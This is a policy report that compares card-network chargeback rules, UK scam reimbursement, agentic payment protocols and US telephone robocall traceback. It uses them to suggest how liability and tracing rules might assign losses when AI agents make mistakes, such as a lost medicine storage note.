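Insurers can limit what they will pay for one event, restrict how many of their policyholders depend on the same model, or pass part of the risk to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. To do any of this, insurers need to know which model and version each agent uses, so agent identifiers would help them as well as injured people. A limit per event leaves customers with the rest of the loss. If the insurer paid at most $100 million for the faulty update, the 400 policyholders would bear the other $140 million.

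Weil and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, partly to guarantee victims a minimum level of compensation, as compulsory car insurance does. They also recognise that the largest disasters, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, may be too big to insure. For ordinary agents such as the three in the medicine case, compulsory insurance would protect patients if a builder could not pay. But if insurers refused to cover AI, the requirement would effectively ban any builder too small to cover the risk from its own funds.

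## How payment networks assign losses between members

A customer of a bank in Ohio can use a card in a shop whose bank is in Lisbon, although the two banks have no contract with each other. Each bank instead has a contract with a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, that requires it to follow the network's rules. A hundred banks therefore need 100 agreements rather than one for every pair. When a purchase goes wrong, the rules already determine which bank pays first and how it can object.

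### One disputed purchase

The issuer is the bank that supplied the cardholder's card, and the acquirer is the bank that processes the merchant's card sales. Visa says its rules govern how its client financial institutions take part in the system, so the rules apply to cardholders and merchants only through their contracts with those banks. Visa's rulebook (2024) covers membership, disputes, arbitration, counterfeit losses and penalties for breaking the rules.

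Suppose someone uses stolen card details to buy headphones from an online shop. The card's issuer can reverse the payment through a chargeback. It must choose a reason code, a number that identifies the type of complaint and determines the deadline and the relevant evidence. On Mastercard's network, code 4837 means the cardholder did not authorise the purchase. According to Elavon's *Chargeback reason codes*, the time limit for this code is 120 days from the transaction, and it accounted for 41% of Mastercard chargebacks in 2024.

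| Stage | What happens | Who is $400 short afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The issuer pays the acquirer, which pays the shop | Cardholder |
| Complaint | The cardholder reports the charge, and the issuer credits her account | Issuer |
| Chargeback | The issuer takes $400 back from the acquirer, which takes it from the shop | Merchant |
| Response | The shop sends evidence that the cardholder made the purchase, and the money returns to it | Issuer |
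| Pre-arbitration | The issuer disputes the evidence, and the acquirer accepts or refuses the claim | Merchant if the acquirer accepts, otherwise still the issuer |
| Arbitration | Mastercard decides | The losing side |

Adyen, a payment processor, says the issuer has 45 days from the shop's response to begin pre-arbitration. Visa usually allows 120 days for the first complaint, 30 days for each response and 10 days to request arbitration, according to Chargeflow's *Visa Chargeback Dispute Rules, Fees & Time Limits (2026 Playbook)* (2025). A bank that misses a deadline normally loses, even if it had the better case. Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) also describes an appeal after the ruling.

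If the shop has closed, the acquirer bears the loss. This gives acquirers a reason to vet merchants and drop those that attract too many complaints. Merchant fees also give the system a steady source of money. At a rate of 2%, the $400 purchase would bring in $8, most of which usually goes to the issuer and the rest to the network and the acquirer.

Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. Courts could not handle that many cases, and few people would sue over $400.

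### Three ways to avoid a full inquiry into fault

#### The weaker technology pays

Criminals can copy a card's magnetic stripe much more easily than its chip. US issuers used to bear most losses from counterfeit cards used in shops, so shops had little reason to buy terminals that could read chips. From October 2015, the networks moved the loss to the side with the weaker technology:

| Card | Shop's terminal | Who bears a counterfeit loss |
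|---|---|---|
| Chip | Stripe only | Acquirer, which usually passes it to the shop |
| Stripe only | Reads chips | Issuer |
| Chip | Reads chips | Issuer |
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Issuer |

The banks need to know only what the card and the terminal could do, not whether the shop was careless. Each side can protect itself by upgrading without waiting for the other. An older edition of Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide* lists the chip liability shift as a ground for a chargeback. Disputes under its codes, 4870 and 4871, skip pre-arbitration and go to arbitration.

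When both sides have equally good technology, comparing them doesn't settle who bears the loss, so the network needs a default, which here is the issuer. The rule also did nothing about online purchases, where no terminal reads the chip, and criminals increasingly turned to online fraud.

#### The consumer's loss has a legal limit

US law limits what consumers lose when someone takes their money without authority. For debit cards and electronic transfers, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E limit the loss to $50 if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning it is missing, and to $500 after that. Consumers who wait more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorised transfer risk losing whatever the thief takes between the end of the 60 days and their report. The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z limit the loss on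 a credit card to $50. The card networks generally waive even these amounts.

Suppose a consumer notices on Monday that her debit card is missing. A thief takes $100 that day and $300 the following Monday. If she tells her bank by Wednesday, she loses at most $50. If she waits until after the second theft, she can lose $350, which is $50 from the first theft plus the $300 an earlier report would have prevented.

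The limits on a cardholder's liability depend on how quickly she reports the loss, not on how carefully she looked after the card. Even writing the PIN on it does not raise them. She can easily report a loss promptly, while the bank is better placed to detect unusual payments. But the limits apply only to unauthorised payments, so they do not protect a victim whom a fraudster persuades to send the money herself.

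#### The sending and receiving firms each pay half

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a victim is tricked into sending money to a fraudster. Since 7 October 2024, Britain has required the firm that sent the money to reimburse an eligible victim, and that firm can recover half from the firm whose customer received it. Neither firm has to prove that the other made a mistake. The duty covers up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending firm may deduct up to £100. If a victim loses £10,000 and the firm deducts the full £100, the victim receives £9,900 and each firm pays £4,950.

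The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms returned £316 million in the 18 months to 31 March 2026, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims. They closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected 3% because the customer had not taken enough care.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, estimates that the value of these scams was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, leaving a net benefit of £17–29 million. Every receiving firm now had to pay half of the reimbursable losses, which gave it a new reason to look for accounts that criminals were using.

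The rule covered every firm at once, so the evaluators had no comparison group. They point out that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest. This fits their explanation, but unusually high rates often fall without a change in policy. The trade body UK Finance reported more claims in 2025, which appears to conflict with the evaluation. However, UK Finance counts a scam when a firm closes the claim, and Frontier Economics attributes the rise largely to older investment scams that victims had only recently reported.

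Critics quoted in Payment Expert's *UK's APP fraud rules branded an 'expensive refund mechanism'* (2026) argue that the rules refund victims without stopping the scams. The evaluation is evidence that the rules do prevent some scams, although some fraud may have moved to payments they don't cover, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. Across all APP scams, including those outside the rules, firms reimbursed 65% of losses, up from 54%, but rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because firms keep records differently.

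### When an agent makes the purchase

Now suppose a user asks a shopping agent for headphones under $300 and it spends $400. Nobody stole anything, and the shop delivered what the agent ordered. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains how US law would treat the payment:

- **Debit card or bank transfer:** A consumer who gives an agent her credentials has presumably authorised the payment, even if the agent exceeded her instructions. She bears the loss unless she can recover it from the agent's provider.
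- **Credit card:** The payment is probably authorised too, but she can dispute goods that she did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. If she succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss.
- **Business payment order:** The customer is generally bound if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes a gap in Regulation E, which separates authorised from unauthorised payments but has no category for payments by an agent that had access and bought the wrong thing. Payment companies are trying to fill the gap with better evidence of what the user approved.

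#### Google's signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of permission. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers paying for it. A purchase works as follows:

1. The merchant signs the final checkout, including the items and the price.
2. Software calculates a hash of the signed checkout and puts it in both mandates, so that nobody can attach them to a different purchase unnoticed.
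3. If the user is present, she sees the final checkout and signs both mandates on a screen that no AI model controls.
4. If she is absent, she will have signed limits in advance, such as "headphones, under $300". The agent then signs the purchase with its own key.
5. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures and any limits, and return signed receipts.

In a dispute, an investigator can recalculate the hash and match the mandates to the receipts. If the user signed a $300 limit, the merchant or a payment company should have refused a $400 purchase. If neither did, the investigator can see the discrepancy in the records.

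Under AP2, the agent drafts the mandates that the user signs. If the user said "under $300" but the agent wrote "under $500", and she approved the text without noticing, her signature is evidence against her. An earlier version of the protocol distinguishes a wrong choice that the user approved from one that she did not. AP2 also states that each payment network will set its own liability terms, so the mandates provide evidence but do not determine who pays.

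Some mistakes don't show up even in perfect records. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within every limit the user set, but leaves her one hour to clear customs and check her bags in again. The mandate would prove that the ticket met her conditions, but that proof would be of little use to her.

#### Visa, Mastercard, OpenAI and Stripe

Visa introduced rules for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). A company that lets users pay through agents must register with Visa, authenticate the user's instructions, enforce the limits and keep records. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* quotes a rule that makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". By July, Visa had reported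 live agent purchases from independent European merchants.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps merchants recognise approved agents. Mastercard's public transaction rules had no provisions specifically for agents when FBT Gibbons reviewed them, and the network was relying on its Agent Pay programme. In March, Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, a standard it developed with Google (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). The standard links the consumer's identity, instructions and purchase in one record that reveals tampering (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*). OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol mainly relies on a payment token limited to one merchant and one total.

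| System | What it signs or restricts | What that proves in a dispute | Who bears the loss if the agent misread the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AP2 | Signed checkout, mandates and receipts | What the user approved and the merchant agreed to supply | Depends on the payment network's rules |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Signatures for the agent's approval, the customer's identity and the payment details | Which approved agent acted, for whom and with which payment details | Usually the cardholder under Visa's rule, unless an ordinary ground for dispute applies |
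| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | A tamper-resistant record of the identity, instructions and outcome | Whether the purchase matched the recorded instructions | No specific public rule, so ordinary chargeback rules apply |
| OpenAI and Stripe's protocol | A token restricted to one merchant and cart total | That the payment stayed within those restrictions, but not what the user wanted | Ordinary card rules apply |

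If a criminal takes over an agent that had authenticated properly, the issuer generally bears the fraud loss, according to *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* by Suresh, who works for the payment processor Worldpay. But Suresh finds no settled answer when an agent misunderstands an instruction. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that American Express will cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network. This is the clearest promise to users, but Suresh notes that it protects the cardholder without settling what the merchant may have to absorb.

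The dispute process does not yet account for the new records. TinyFish found no reason code for agent mistakes in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides, and no place in a dispute file for the user's mandate. Visa requires order confirmations to be available for 120 days, which is also the usual time limit for a complaint. If both periods start at the purchase, a company could delete the confirmation just after a cardholder complains on the last day. Keeping it until every stage of a possible dispute has ended would be safer.

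In June 2026, Kaitlin Asrow, the acting head of New York's financial regulator, indicated that her department was considering how existing consumer protections should apply to agentic commerce, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York's Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*. In November, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026).

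That position makes economic sense, because the provider can improve how its agent interprets instructions and the user can't. But it would also encourage some people to blame the agent for a purchase they merely regret. A signed mandate helps expose false claims when the instruction was specific, such as a price limit. It helps much less when the instruction was vague, such as "a good hotel", because an honest user and a dishonest one could produce the same record.

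### How far the analogy holds

The card system works partly because companies within it control who can take part. Visa can refuse to register an agent provider, and an acquirer can drop a merchant. By contrast, anyone can publish an agent card under the A2A standard, and no body can expel its owner from the open internet. Entry may become more tightly controlled for shopping agents. Adams (2026), in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, reports that Visa and Mastercard are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared protocol for identifying agents.

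Gatekeepers can also exclude competitors. In March 2026 a US federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into users' Amazon accounts without Amazon's permission, even though the users had agreed. According to CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), upholding the ruling would give platforms broad power to block other companies' agents. A network that can expel unsafe agents therefore needs published criteria for expulsion and an independent appeals process.

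Standard messages make card disputes easier to resolve as well. A payment message contains an amount, a merchant, a card and a date, and nearly every complaint fits a known code. Agents can exchange ordinary sentences about almost any task, and A2A does not define what those sentences mean. AP2 is more precise because it covers only purchases, but even its current version does not cover permission that one shopping agent passes to another.

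Card losses are also easy to measure and reverse. If a cardholder disputes a $400 purchase, the loss is $400, and a chargeback can return it. But an $80 medicine can lead to a $600,000 injury. A chargeback might return the clinic's $80 if it paid by card, but it can't undo the patient's illness.

The last difference is that card networks earn a fee from each payment and can spend some of it on rules, monitoring and arbitration. Agents can exchange messages under open standards without paying anyone, so nobody collects money for a dispute system. Even when agents do make payments, consumers may not be protected. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, but according to FBT Gibbons it gives consumers no right to a chargeback.

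### A rulebook for the medicine case

Suppose the clinic, the pharmacy and the courier firm had all belonged to a network for ordering medicines. A, B and C, which built their agents, would not need to be members. The network could require members to use certified agents, and members could recover losses from the builders by contract, much as an acquirer recovers a chargeback from a shop.

The most useful rule would have been a compulsory field for storage temperature. The pharmacy's agent would have to complete it, and the courier's agent would have to confirm it before collecting the parcel. That would probably have prevented the injury. The network could then copy the chip-card shift:

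| Pharmacy's agent | Courier's agent | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the temperature field | Cannot read the field | Courier firm |
| Cannot send the field | Can read the field | Pharmacy |
| Sends the field | Reads the field | Depends on the default rule |
| Cannot send the field | Cannot read the field | Depends on the default rule |

The actual medicine case belongs in the last row. The order format had no temperature field, so neither agent had the better technology and the shift would not have settled who pays. If the default were an equal split, as in Britain, the pharmacy and the courier firm would each pay $300,000 without waiting for a court to find fault. But a cap like Britain's would undermine the rule. The £85,000 limit covers more than 95% of the value of reimbursable scams, while a similar limit on injuries would leave the most seriously hurt patients bearing much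 of their loss.

The members would also have to guarantee payment, since the patient might otherwise depend on a courier firm with no money. She would keep her right to sue, so a fast payment would be most useful to her as an advance on any later award. The businesses and builders would be left to argue about their final shares.

A rulebook can require a field only after someone realises that agents need it. Card networks had seen years of counterfeit fraud before they moved the loss to shops without chip readers, and they gave the shops time to upgrade. If the medicine case was the first of its kind, the network's rules might not have included a temperature field either. Only the default rule would then have helped the patient, though the network could add the field before the next order.

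## How telephone networks connect rivals and trace bad calls

Banks choose to join a card network, but US law requires telephone companies to connect with one another, even with competitors. This lets anyone call anyone, but it also lets fraudsters reach most phones in the country through whichever carrier checks its customers least. Carriers and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, have therefore built a system for tracing illegal calls and cutting off the carriers that let them in. Unlike chargebacks, the system does not return victims' money.

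### The duty to connect

Section 251 of the Communications Act requires every telecommunications carrier to connect with other carriers, either directly or through a third company. Local carriers have further duties, such as letting customers keep their numbers when they switch carriers. The strictest duties apply to incumbents, the companies that already served an area when Congress opened local service to competition in 1996. Incumbents must negotiate in good faith and let competitors connect at any technically feasible point.

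Section 252 sets out how the companies agree on terms. PolicyRisk's *Title 47, Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs* summarises the procedure:

1. The competitor asks to connect, and the two companies can negotiate almost any terms they like.
2. If they cannot agree, either can ask the state regulator to arbitrate between the 135th and 160th day after the request.
3. The regulator reviews the result. It can reject a negotiated agreement only if the agreement discriminates against other carriers or harms the public interest. If the regulator does nothing for 90 days, or 30 days for an arbitrated agreement, the agreement counts as approved.
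4. The regulator publishes the agreement, and other carriers can ask for the same terms.

When Verizon and Global NAPs, a smaller carrier, couldn't settle every issue in their Massachusetts agreement, Global NAPs asked the state regulator to arbitrate. The regulator decided the dispute in December 2002. Global NAPs then tried to adopt another carrier's agreement instead, but in February 2003 the regulator ordered it to sign the arbitrated one, as Verizon had requested. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that order. A carrier can therefore adopt another carrier's terms, but it can't do so to avoid the result of an arbitration it has lost.

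Interconnection agreements also cover faults, commonly requiring each carrier to follow shared technical standards and repair its own side of the connection. If service fails, one carrier usually owes the other only a credit for the affected service, with exceptions for harm such as physical injury. On a link costing $3,000 a month, a one-day failure would bring a credit of about $100, even if the other carrier lost far more business. The main remedy for harm to the network itself is disconnection. Verizon's standard terms have let a carrier give ten days' written notice and then disconnect another carrier that impairs its service, or disconnect it immediately in an emergency.

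### Signing calls and registering carriers

Robocalls are automated calls, and many illegal ones display a false number. STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards, makes numbers harder to fake. The carrier that puts a call on the network signs the caller's number and adds a grade, called an attestation, for how much it knows about the caller. The grades are A, B and C (unrelated to the companies in the medicine case). The last carrier checks the signature before the phone rings.

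TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) gives figures from hundreds of carriers that use the company's software:

| Attestation | What the signing carrier vouches for | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls with this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, who has the right to use the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
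| C | It knows only where the call entered its network | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The grades are informative on average, since a call graded C was nearly five times as likely to be a robocall as one graded A. But carriers grade their own traffic, and among the ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls, 71% of signed calls were graded A.

The FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), a report to Congress, describes calls made to New Hampshire voters two days before the state's 2024 presidential primary, in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The carrier, Lingo Telecom, had graded the calls A, although the displayed number belonged to a political operative with no connection to the caller. The FCC fined the man behind the calls $6 million and proposed a $2 million fine for Lingo, which settled.

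Carriers must also file a certification in the Robocall Mitigation Database, along with a plan for preventing illegal calls. Other carriers may not accept calls directly from a company that is not listed there. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, reports 10,872 listed providers in April 2026. Each provider must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the carriers sending it calls are not using it for large volumes of illegal traffic.

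### Tracing one call through four carriers

Suppose a retired teacher gets a recorded call that claims to be from her bank. Her carrier reports it to the Industry Traceback Group, the industry body that the FCC has chosen to trace suspicious calls. The call passed through four carriers, but each knows only which company handed it the call, so the group has to work backwards:

| Carrier asked | What its records show |
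|---|---|
| Carrier 4, which serves the teacher | The call came from carrier 3 |
| Carrier 3 | The call came from carrier 2 |
| Carrier 2 | The call came from carrier 1 |
| Carrier 1, where the call began | The name and account of the customer that made the call |

Carriers must answer within 24 hours, so this trace takes at most four days if everyone complies. Carrier 1 can then warn or cut off its customer, and the group can refer the case to the FCC or prosecutors. In the early days of tracing, investigators needed a separate subpoena for each carrier. The group's director told Congress that the work once took months and now takes hours or days (Bercu, 2025, *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu*).

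If carrier 2 does not answer, the trace ends there, but carrier 2 becomes a target for enforcement. On 13 November 2026 the FCC removed eight providers from the database for ignoring repeated trace requests and gave other carriers two days to stop accepting calls from those providers, according to Keith's *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (2026).

The FCC can also act against a carrier that answers but keeps sending illegal calls. It first tells the carrier to investigate and stop the traffic. If the carrier doesn't, the FCC gives it a final chance to comply, and can then order the carriers directly connected to it to refuse all its calls, starting 30 days later. In October 2026 the FCC ordered carriers to block a company called Digital Solutions (Keith, 2026, *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations*).

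### What the system has achieved

The Industry Traceback Group (2025) traced 3,606 suspected illegal robocalls in 2024, each representing many more similar calls. The average trace took 4.9 steps. The group identified 714 providers, and 77 providers failed to answer at least three requests, down from 94 the year before. In 69% of completed traces, the carrier where the call began warned or dropped the caller, down from 84% in 2023.

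The FCC removed more than 1,400 companies from the database between January 2025 and November 2026. That figure overstates how many robocallers it caught, because it removed over 1,200 of those companies in August 2025 after warning 2,411 companies about deficient filings. An earlier group of 185 is the only one in which the FCC said every company had appeared in a trace.

Removal also does not automatically end a company's right to sign calls. STI-GA (2026), the body that governs STIR/SHAKEN, reviewed the removed companies, found only 52 it might expel, and expelled a few of them. One reason is that a company can let one database entry lapse while keeping another under an affiliate's name.

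Bercu reports that robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fell by more than 70% between their peak of 4.5 million in 2017 and mid-2025. Complaints to the FCC about false caller ID, which STIR/SHAKEN directly targets, fell from 57,075 in 2021 to 29,180 in 2024. But complaints to the FCC about sales calls to people on the Do Not Call list rose by 26% in 2024, and the FTC reports that its Do Not Call complaints also rose in fiscal 2025, to over 2.6 million.

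Tracing probably contributed to the long-term fall, but during the same period carriers also introduced software that blocks suspicious calls, and nobody has separated the effects. Bercu says that fraud losses rose by 25–30% in 2024 as criminals moved from mass robocalls to live calls aimed at particular people.

### Older networks and foreign gateways

STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use internet technology. If carrier 2 passes the teacher's call to carrier 3 over older equipment, the signature is lost and carrier 4 cannot check it. The group can still trace the call, because tracing uses each carrier's own call records.

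In August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, up from the 38.0% reported in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers* reports an estimate by the analytics company TNS that 85% of calls between the largest carriers were signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of calls between smaller ones.

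Calls from abroad enter through a gateway provider, the first US carrier to receive them. This provider must answer trace requests within 24 hours and know which companies send it calls, according to the Federal Register (2025), but the FCC has less power over the foreign carriers that send them. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that about half of traces ended abroad in 2020 and fewer than 10% in 2025.

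That looks like a large improvement, but the figures depend on where providers say they are based. Traces found at least 30 new providers a month in 2025, most of them claiming to be in the United States. Bercu describes networks of shell companies that pose as American businesses, send illegal calls until they are caught, and return under new names. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC voted on 19 November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers. This closes one route, but a shell company can still buy service from a careless US carrier.

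Carriers earn money from the calls they carry, so they have a reason to be careless. The FCC's 2026 proposal cites an analysis in which 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls. The FCC wants to make every carrier check the ownership, finances and address of the companies that send it calls. State attorneys general are also investigating larger carriers that passed on suspicious calls, according to the Idaho Attorney General's *Attorney General Labrador Begins Phase 2 of Operation Robocall Roundup*.

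### Why the origin matters less for agents

Carriers generally deliver a call's content unchanged. If a recorded message is fraudulent when the teacher hears it, it was fraudulent when the caller sent it, so finding the caller usually means finding the wrongdoer. Agents interpret what they receive and send on something different. Tracing the medicine order in the same way would lead to the clinic, which has the weakest connection to the mistake:

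| Business asked | Who sent you the order? | What did you change? |
|---|---|---|
| Courier firm | The pharmacy | Its software removed the storage note |
| Pharmacy | The clinic | Its agent substituted a product that must stay cold, and added a note |
| Clinic | Nobody, because its agent placed the order | Nothing |

The useful answers are in the last column, so a trace of agents has to collect more than the senders' names. Finding the origin would still be enough in some cases, such as when a criminal's agent sends a fraudulent invoice that other agents pass on unchanged.

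An agent can also combine information from several sources, while a phone call normally follows a single path. If every agent relied on three others, tracing a problem back four steps could mean checking 120 agents (3 + 9 + 27 + 81).

Even on the telephone network, finding where a call came from does not always establish who is at fault. In about 7% of completed traces in 2024, providers said that someone had hacked a customer's system or account to make the calls. A deployer whose agent sent a harmful instruction could give the same explanation.

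### What could transfer to agents

**A duty to answer trace requests** would be the most valuable rule to copy. In the medicine case, an investigator with a credible report of an injury could ask the courier firm, the pharmacy and the clinic for their records of the order. If each had to reply within 24 hours, the investigator could learn within three days, without suing, that the note had disappeared inside the courier's system. The rule would also need to require companies to keep the records.

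The law could limit who may start a trace, to prevent people from using traces to get trade secrets or patients' data. The Industry Traceback Group accepts a case only if a credible source reports the call, the traffic appears fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and the case justifies the effort. For AI agents, a serious injury or loss would have to replace the second condition, because an interaction harm may involve no unlawful message.

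With **graded attestation**, a signer could tell an agent how much it has checked about the sender. The top grade could mean that the signer knows the deployer and has confirmed the agent's authority for this transaction. A middle grade could mean that the signer knows only the deployer, and the lowest could mean that the signer received the message from an unknown agent. These grades would help against impostors but not in the medicine case, where all three agents would have earned the top grade.

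A second grade could show whether the message was passed on unchanged, converted to another format, or altered. If the courier's system had been required to mark the order as "converted, one note removed", its agent could have stopped and asked for help. But the company that grades a message may be the one that damaged it, and Lingo's A grades show the risk of relying on the label alone. The recipient should therefore also be able to compare the message with a signed hash of the original.

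**Exclusion from the network** works for telephones because the FCC can order every carrier directly connected to an offender to refuse its calls. For agents, a registry or a large platform could exclude companies only from its own system. Exclusion suits a company that ignores trace requests or repeatedly sends fraudulent messages. It would be a poor response the first time a careful builder's agent is involved in an interaction harm, because removing C's agent would not stop another courier's agent from losing the next note. Experience with telephones also suggests recording who owns each excluded company, so that the same people can't return under another name.

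A public rating would be a milder sanction. The FCC is considering one for carriers' efforts against robocalls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*). A similar rating for AI agent companies could show how often each one answers trace requests on time and fixes the problems the traces reveal.

### What a duty to connect would change

A telephone carrier can't refuse to connect with a company merely because it is new, small or a competitor. But it must refuse calls from a company that the FCC has removed from its Robocall Mitigation Database. Carriers therefore have less freedom to choose their partners, and the regulator decides when one is too risky.

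The AI AGENT Act would impose a similar duty on large online platforms. If the law extended that duty to pharmacies, they could no longer deal only with couriers whose agents they had tested. That would remove one of the best protections against interaction harm, since a pharmacy may have good reason to distrust an agent long before a regulator has enough evidence to exclude it.

A safer version would let a company set technical conditions if it published them and applied them to everyone. For example, the pharmacy could require the temperature field and the acknowledgement, and suspend any courier's agent that did not support them. A rejected company, like one expelled from a payment network, would need a fast, independent appeal. The timetable in section 252 is far too slow for agents that meet during a task, but the section's rule letting other carriers adopt published terms would suit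 them well.

Companies should be less liable for accepting another company's agent when they have less freedom to refuse it. If the law forced the pharmacy to accept the courier's agent, a court could hardly blame the pharmacy for choosing it. The pharmacy and company B would still be responsible for their own precautions.

The case for a duty to connect is strongest when refusal would cut people off, for example if a dominant telephone company rejected calls from a small one. The case is much weaker for medicine deliveries if the pharmacy can choose among several couriers, because a patient gains little if the pharmacy has to accept the riskiest one.
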